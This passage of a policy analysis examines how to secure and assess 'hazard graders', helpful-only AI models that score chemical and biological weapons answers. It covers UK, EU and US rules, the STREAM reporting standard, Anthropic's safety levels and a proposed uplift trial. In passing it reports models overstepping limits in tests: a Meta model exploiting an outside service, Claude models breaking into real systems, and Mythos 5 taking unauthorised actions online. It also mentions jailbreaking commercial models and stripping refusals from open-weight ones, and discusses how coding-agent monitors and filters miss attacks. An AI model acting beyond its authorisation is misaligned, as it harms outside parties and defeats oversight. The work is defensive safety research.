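An evaluator's mistakes can also affect people outside the test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. A similar mistake could expose a grader's rubrics, even if the developer had protected its own systems well.

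### Graders made without the developer's help

No British law requires developers to give AISI their models. eWeek reported in August 2026 that the government hadn't announced mandatory testing before release, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of its approach. The following month, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release for the first time, although similar American organisations got access.

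An evaluator without a developer's helpful-only model can still build a hazard grader. One way is to jailbreak a commercial model, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro for their chemical-weapons test. Another is to download an open-weight model and remove its refusals.

A jailbroken commercial model still runs on its developer's servers. The developer may be able to log the queries and block the jailbreak, but it hasn't vetted the people using the grader or agreed to what they are doing. If the developer blocks the jailbreak, the evaluator may lose its grader halfway through a test. The evaluator also has to keep the jailbreak secret, because anyone who obtained it could use it to ask the same model for weapons advice.

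The original developer of an open-weight model can't see or stop what an evaluator does with it, so the only logs and access limits are the ones the evaluator sets up. Those controls have to protect whatever the evaluator adds to the public model, such as an expert rubric or further training on experts' marks. A retrained copy would differ from the public model, and a small one would be easy to steal.

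Refusing to share a helpful-only model protects that model but may move the grading somewhere less secure. A developer could instead run the grader itself and return only scores. Outsiders would not get open access to the model, but they would have to rely on the developer's grader to mark the developer's own product. They could check the grader by including some answers that experts had already marked, some of them wrong, without telling the developer which those were.

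### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which may also use such models, and another £120 million for AISI (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic (reproduced in *Great Britain*, St Kitts Nevis Observer).

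Those commitments include "trusted access" to the companies' models, which Google DeepMind will also look to provide. OpenAI will give access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, which it describes as supporting developers of countermeasures and government partners with public-health and biodefence missions. The government's description doesn't mention helpful-only models. If trusted access includes an exemption from blocking classifiers, the lab will be using safeguard-free variants, though these may still refuse some requests because of their training. Much of the companies' contribution is model credits, which normally pay for models running on a company's own servers. In that case, the companies would keep the weights and could log the lab staff's queries.

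The lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports a second aim, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. That would probably involve testing models and grading dangerous answers, but the government hasn't listed it as part of the initial work. Even the work on treatments could produce sensitive graders. A model that ranks vaccines by how well they stop a pathogen might be able to rank changes to the pathogen by how well they evade a vaccine, just as a drug company's toxicity predictor could be made to search for poisons.

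### What the European code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and directly addresses versions with few safeguards.

Developers that sign the chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version of a released model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Models that are about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, are exempt. The developer can provide access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies, and may set different security measures and selection criteria for this version than for the ordinary one.

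Signatories must also protect their models from theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders, throughout the models' lives. A helpful-only version of a covered model keeps that protection when used as a grader. But the Code has no separate rules for graders. Its security requirements are mainly about the model's weights and the ways of reaching them, and a stolen rubric wouldn't give anyone the weights.

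The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This follows the same reasoning as marginal uplift, but it works less well for graders, because an old helpful-only model with an excellent rubric might judge weapons plans better than the best public model does without one and still be exempt. The Code also applies only to developers, so it places no duties on an evaluator that strips the refusals from a downloaded model and uses it to grade.

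### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses developers' internal use of models in more detail. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of those risk assessments.

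A helpful-only version of a covered model falls within these rules when a large developer uses it as a grader. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A grader that gave an employee this help would fit the definition. But the law doesn't mention graders, and the developer decides how much detail about them to include in its framework. A developer could comply by describing internal risk in general terms, without addressing who can query its graders.

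The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Textbooks can therefore count as part of the baseline, unlike answers from a downloaded chatbot. This makes the law stricter than a marginal-uplift test that counts open-weight models among the help already available. A developer couldn't dismiss the risk from its grader just because an open-weight model with its safeguards removed gives the same advice.

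SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception clearly covers giving SecureBio a helpful-only model to test, but less clearly covers giving it the same model to grade another company's answers, because SecureBio would then be evaluating a different model from the one it was lent.

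The rules on reporting incidents would not cover many problems with graders. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Contractors used an API key to reach Mythos Preview, but they never took the weights and nobody reported any injuries, so a similar case involving a grader probably wouldn't qualify under that rule.

New York's RAISE Act might once have covered such a case, because the version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 counted unauthorised use of a model as a safety incident if the use showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law, including its requirements on internal use, much closer to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws apply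 to the companies that train the largest models, so they don't cover an evaluator that only downloads a model and removes its refusals.

### What STREAM asks evaluators to report

The most specific questions about graders come from a voluntary reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which its developers wrote after consulting 23 experts, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. Each earns one point if a report fully meets it and half a point if it partly does. Three of the criteria deal with automated graders:

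- which base model did the grading, and how anyone had modified it
- how the grading process worked
- whether anyone compared the grader with human graders or other automated ones

The first of these should lead evaluators to disclose when a grader has no safeguards. A developer that used a helpful-only model would have to name the base model and explain that it had trained the refusals out. An evaluator that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would have to report that change too. The third criterion would show whether anyone had checked for the kind of leniency that AISI's experts found. But it covers only whether a comparison took place, so a report can meet it even if the grader did badly. Readers have to judge the quality of the test themselves, because STREAM assesses only how fully evaluators report it.

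The standard's sample report blacks out roughly 1,000 words of procedures from a high-scoring answer about modifying a pathogen. Developers can leave such sensitive details out of a public report without losing points if they show them to an independent party, such as a safety institute, and that party confirms this in the report. This lets someone outside the company check the grading without the rubric being published, but it also creates another copy of the rubric or answer that the independent party has to protect.

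None of the 28 criteria covers who could query the grader, where it ran, or what happened to its rubrics and records afterwards. A developer could earn full marks for describing a helpful-only grader that hundreds of its staff could query freely. The arrangement for sensitive details could be extended to these points. An institute that already sees the rubric in confidence could check who has access to the grader, and the public report would need only a sentence saying that the institute had checked.

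## Whether a grader needs its own dangerous-capability assessment

Developers already run dangerous-capability evaluations on their helpful-only models. If a hazard grader is just one of those models with a new prompt, the developer may learn nothing new from a separate assessment.

### The case for relying on the parent model's tests

Tests of a helpful-only model show how much it could help someone who can ask it anything. That person could also ask it to grade their plans, so someone who gets only verdicts from the same model can't get more help from it.

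Anthropic treats protection in a similar way, giving a derivative the same AI Safety Level (ASL) as the model it came from. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds blocking classifiers, vetting of exempt users and stronger defences against theft. Opus 4.6 is an ASL-3 model, so a helpful-only version of it also gets ASL-3 protection.

The bioweapons-planning trial that Deloitte graded helped Anthropic decide which models needed ASL-3 protection. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%. The Opus 4 score was below that, but its margin of error was 13 points, so the true score could have been above it. Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protection because the company couldn't rule out the need, and kept Sonnet 4 at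 ASL-2.

Anthropic has since required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It saves the expensive trials for weaker models whose level is in doubt, so it never ran one on Opus 4.6. In May 2026, Anthropic ran weapons evaluations on Claude Opus 4.8, but its overall conclusion was only that the model didn't go beyond the company's most capable one.

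The argument is hard to fault for a grader made from one of these strong models, because the grader already has the higher level and the trial behind that level gave people open access, which is the more dangerous kind. The argument is weaker if the grader has something its parent model lacked, or if nobody has fully tested the parent. Weak parents are a particular concern, because a grader built on Sonnet 4 would inherit ASL-2 even if an expert rubric made its verdicts better than those of Opus 4.

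### Graders that differ from their parents

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, can make a grader differ from its parent model. Anthropic's inventory of its models has a category for those that the company or its customers have fine-tuned. Anthropic describes their capability as "presumably similar" to that of the underlying models and says that nobody has evaluated their alignment. A separate category covers internal models with narrow jobs, such as producing the preference scores that Anthropic uses in reinforcement learning. These models are a kind of grader, though not necessarily of hazardous answers. Anthropic says none of them was more capable than Opus 4.6.

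The presumption is reasonable after light training. It is less reliable if a developer has trained the model on thousands of expert grades for biology protocols, because the model may have learned which mistakes make a protocol fail. Tests that ask it to write protocols might not detect this knowledge. If the training also made it worse at conversation, it could even score lower than its parent model on those tests while grading more accurately.

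Training can also change how a model grades when that isn't the aim. Anthropic asked a helpful-only version of Opus to grade the simulated behaviour of other models, and found it much more permissive of cooperation with harmful requests. The company says it doesn't generally use helpful-only models for this kind of grading, which doesn't involve judging whether the help would work. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a grader judges answers as its parent model would.

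Rubrics and software can change a grader's performance without any training. Anthropic's monitoring of its own coding agents shows why evaluators need to test the whole system. In February, the monitoring model caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. A second model then filtered out common false alarms, but Anthropic hadn't evaluated that filter. According to Mowshowitz, the August report shows that the filtering stage of the company's newer monitors cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also lost most of the genuine detections. If a filter kept only 40% of genuine detections, a monitor that caught 91% of attacks would catch only 36% once the filter was added. Testing a hazard grader without its rubric could be just as misleading about how it performs with the rubric.

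Tools add risks that written questions don't measure. Claude models have broken into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took unauthorised actions online. Web search may also improve a grader's verdicts, so an assessment should include whatever tools the grader will have.

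An outside evaluator who strips the refusals from an open-weight model inherits no protection level from the original developer. The developer may have tested its own version, but it hasn't tested this copy, and current laws don't require the evaluator to test it. The evaluator can still compare the stripped model's performance with and without any additions, such as an expert rubric. If the model catches 50% of planted mistakes alone and 80% with the rubric, the rubric accounts for the difference and is the part that most needs protection.

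### Model 2

Sometimes the problem is the parent model itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and had no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff use the model heavily, including to write software and generate training data. Such a model would be an attractive grader because weaker graders miss mistakes that strong models make.

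The August risk report, quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, describes Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall. Its lead on Anthropic's index of general capability is only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The gap is much wider on CoBench, which tests whether models can find the root causes of past problems inside Anthropic. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

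Much of a hazard grader's job is working out why something failed. The CoBench problems came from inside an AI company, so one model's lead on them may not carry over to biology. But the result shows that two models can be close on a general index and much further apart on diagnosis, so a developer could be wrong to assume that a new model grades about as well as the last one.

Mowshowitz gives no weapons results for Model 2. He describes biology evidence that Anthropic had already published about Mythos 5. Anthropic may have run unpublished weapons tests on Model 2, but its rules don't clearly require such tests before staff start using a model.

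Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to cover every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. An internal model doesn't have to be included just because it is better at helping with weapons. Once a model is included for another reason, Anthropic must also assess its weapons risk, though it can analyse similar models together. Grouping Model 2 with Mythos 5 is sensible for deciding how tightly to guard Model 2, but gives little evidence of how well Model 2 would grade.

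The same policy's recommendations for the whole industry come closer to covering hazard graders. The policy recommends that developers ensure even malicious insiders can't use AI to become much more able to cause a catastrophe, which requires accounting for people modifying models without permission and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products. A helpful-only grader is such a tool. However, the recommendation applies only once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and a grader could help a weapon-maker well before then. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following the recommendation unilaterally.

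### Anthropic's review before internal deployment

Anthropic now formally reviews a powerful new model before deploying it internally. For Model 2, according to Mowshowitz, this included a limited deployment in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than a full one and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. Most or all of the evidence came from older checkpoints, versions saved earlier in training. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal use may pose the greatest danger.

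If staff wanted to use Model 2 as a hazard grader, this review would let them keep it away from weapons material until someone had tested it. But the final model might grade better than the older checkpoints, and staff couldn't learn whether it does through discussion alone.

The review is less likely to cover a grader that staff make from a model already in use. Writing a rubric, connecting a search tool or training the model on expert marks doesn't bring a new frontier model into the company, so it might not prompt a review. Graders that outside evaluators build from stripped models never go through the review.

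Anthropic could close the internal gap by reviewing new uses as well as new models. Its February report sets a precedent by listing changes that would call its argument about sabotage into question, such as a new model with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last. A similar list for graders could include training the model on expert marks, giving it a new rubric for hazardous tasks, giving it new tools, and letting more people converse with it.

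A short review also needs better evidence than staff opinion. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February assessment of its models' ability to automate research. Models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A weapons review based on discussion could also end up relying mainly on staff opinion.

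### The regress objection

To find out whether a grader helps people make better plans, someone has to judge the plans. If the judge is another model, it may need its own assessment, which would need another judge, and so on.

In Anthropic's check of its helpful-only Opus, an earlier helpful-only model ran the investigation and the ordinary Opus 4.6 scored the results. If Opus 4.6 shared a blind spot with the helpful-only Opus, the check could have missed it.

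Part of the solution is to assess the grader on harmless tasks. An ordinary model can mark a harmless plan without refusing, and it doesn't need to know anything about weapons. This second judge may still make mistakes, but it doesn't add to the danger because it isn't another hazard grader.

Human experts can then check the grader's accuracy on a sample. They already have the necessary knowledge, so the test doesn't create a new source of it. Suppose they pick out 60 plans that would fail. If the grader accepts none of them, its false-pass rate is probably below 5%. If it accepts six, the rate is probably between 4% and 20%. Experts can disagree, though, and someone who only reads a plan can't be certain that it would fail.

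Tasks with known outcomes can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers can plant mistakes in a sound procedure and count how many the grader catches, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, or have participants assemble harmless DNA and sequence the result. But a grader may do better or worse on hazardous work than on its harmless counterpart.

If none of these methods can establish an upper limit on a grader's ability, the developer can assume the grader is dangerous and protect it accordingly. Anthropic did something similar when it applied its higher level of safeguards to Opus 4 without showing that the model had crossed the threshold for them. This ends the regress because no other judge has to assess the grader. But it treats a grader that returns only a pass or fail the same as one that writes long critiques, so the developer learns nothing about which design is safer.

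### A proposed three-condition test

To compare designs, a developer would have to measure how much help each kind of access gives. Anthropic's bioweapons-planning trial and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial both compared people who could converse with a model to people who couldn't. Neither included a group that received only a grader's verdicts. No developer or institute appears to have published a trial with such a group, so the design below is a proposal.

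Participants would attempt the same harmless tasks, and the researchers would randomly assign each of them to one of three conditions:

| Condition | What participants can use | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No grader | The internet and the best downloadable models | How well people do already |
| Verdict-only access | The same, plus verdicts on the plans they submit | What the verdicts add |
| Open access | The same, plus free conversation with the grader model | What conversation adds beyond verdicts |

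Letting the first group use downloadable models means the test measures marginal uplift. The tasks should have the features that make work on weapons difficult, such as many dependent steps and mistakes that are easy to overlook. AISI's task of making petunias resistant to a pesticide is a reasonable example.

The grader under test must not mark the final plans. Participants with access to it may have learned what it marks highly, so its marks could rise even if their plans were no better. Experts should mark the plans without knowing which group wrote each one, or the researchers should carry out the procedure to see whether it works.

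The researchers should also count how many plans contain no critical errors, because a grader might raise the average score only slightly but remove the one error that would have stopped a plan from working. In Anthropic's trial, people using Opus 4 scored 63%, yet every participant made critical errors.

Suppose 10% of plans have no fatal mistake when people work without a grader, 25% when they see only its verdicts and 30% when they have open access to it. Verdicts then provide most of the uplift, so restricting people to verdicts would offer little protection. If the figures were 10%, 12% and 30%, the restriction would be well worth enforcing.

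A trial with people would need about 58 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50%, and about 330 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%. Anthropic's groups had eight to ten people, enough to detect only very large effects.

Researchers could replace some of the people in the assessment with models, running a weak model hundreds of times to represent a novice and a stronger one to represent a trained scientist. This would also show which of the two gains more from the grader's verdicts. The results would be only a rough guide, since a model doesn't get tired or misread a label in a laboratory, and it may search for the grader's weaknesses more persistently than a person would.

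The researchers should also find out how much of a rubric someone can recover from verdicts. They could give testers a question and a fixed number of submissions, and then ask them to write down the hidden rubric. Some points will be obvious from the question, so another group should guess the rubric without seeing any verdicts. The useful measure is the share of the remaining points that the verdicts reveal:

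recovery = (points found with verdicts − points guessed without) / (all points − points guessed without)

Suppose a rubric has 12 points, and testers guess five from the question alone but find eight when they also see the grader's verdicts. Recovery is then three of the seven points they hadn't guessed, or 43%. The researchers could repeat this test with pass-or-fail verdicts, total scores and separate marks for each point, and with different limits on submissions. An evaluator could then use the results to choose a limit. Some testers should also try to trick the grader into repeating its rubric, since that may be quicker than working it out.

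### What the test would cost

Expert time would probably be the largest expense. With 58 people in each of the three groups, the trial would produce 174 plans. If two experts each spent an hour on every plan, the marking would take 348 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work for one person. The same few experts also write rubrics and check graders, so marking the plans would leave them less time to test new models.

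The test could itself create hazards. The open-access group would talk to a model that doesn't refuse, and some participants might ask it about weapons. For harmless tasks, the researchers could use the ordinary version of the model instead, after checking on a sample that the two versions give similar verdicts. For the recovery test, they could write a harmless rubric with the same structure as the real one, so that testers never reconstruct anything dangerous. An attacker might still learn from the findings which kinds of verdict reveal the most, so the researchers could publish the overall results and keep the most effective ways of probing the grader private.

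Delay is harder to avoid. Hong and colleagues' laboratory work alone took eight weeks. If a developer had to wait that long before using each new grader, it might keep using an old one that misses newer models' mistakes, or release a model before its tests were complete. By the time the results arrived, the developer might be about to replace the grader anyway.

Testing only what has changed would avoid most of these costs. If a developer has fully tested a helpful-only model and adds only a marking prompt, the existing results are enough. If the developer adds a new rubric, it should run the recovery test, which software could do with models as testers. If it trains the model further, it can compare how many planted mistakes the grader and its parent each catch. A model like Model 2 should go through the usual helpful-only weapons tests before it grades hazardous answers. The full trial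 with people is worth running only if a grader does much better than its parent or the best downloadable model, and many people will be able to query it.
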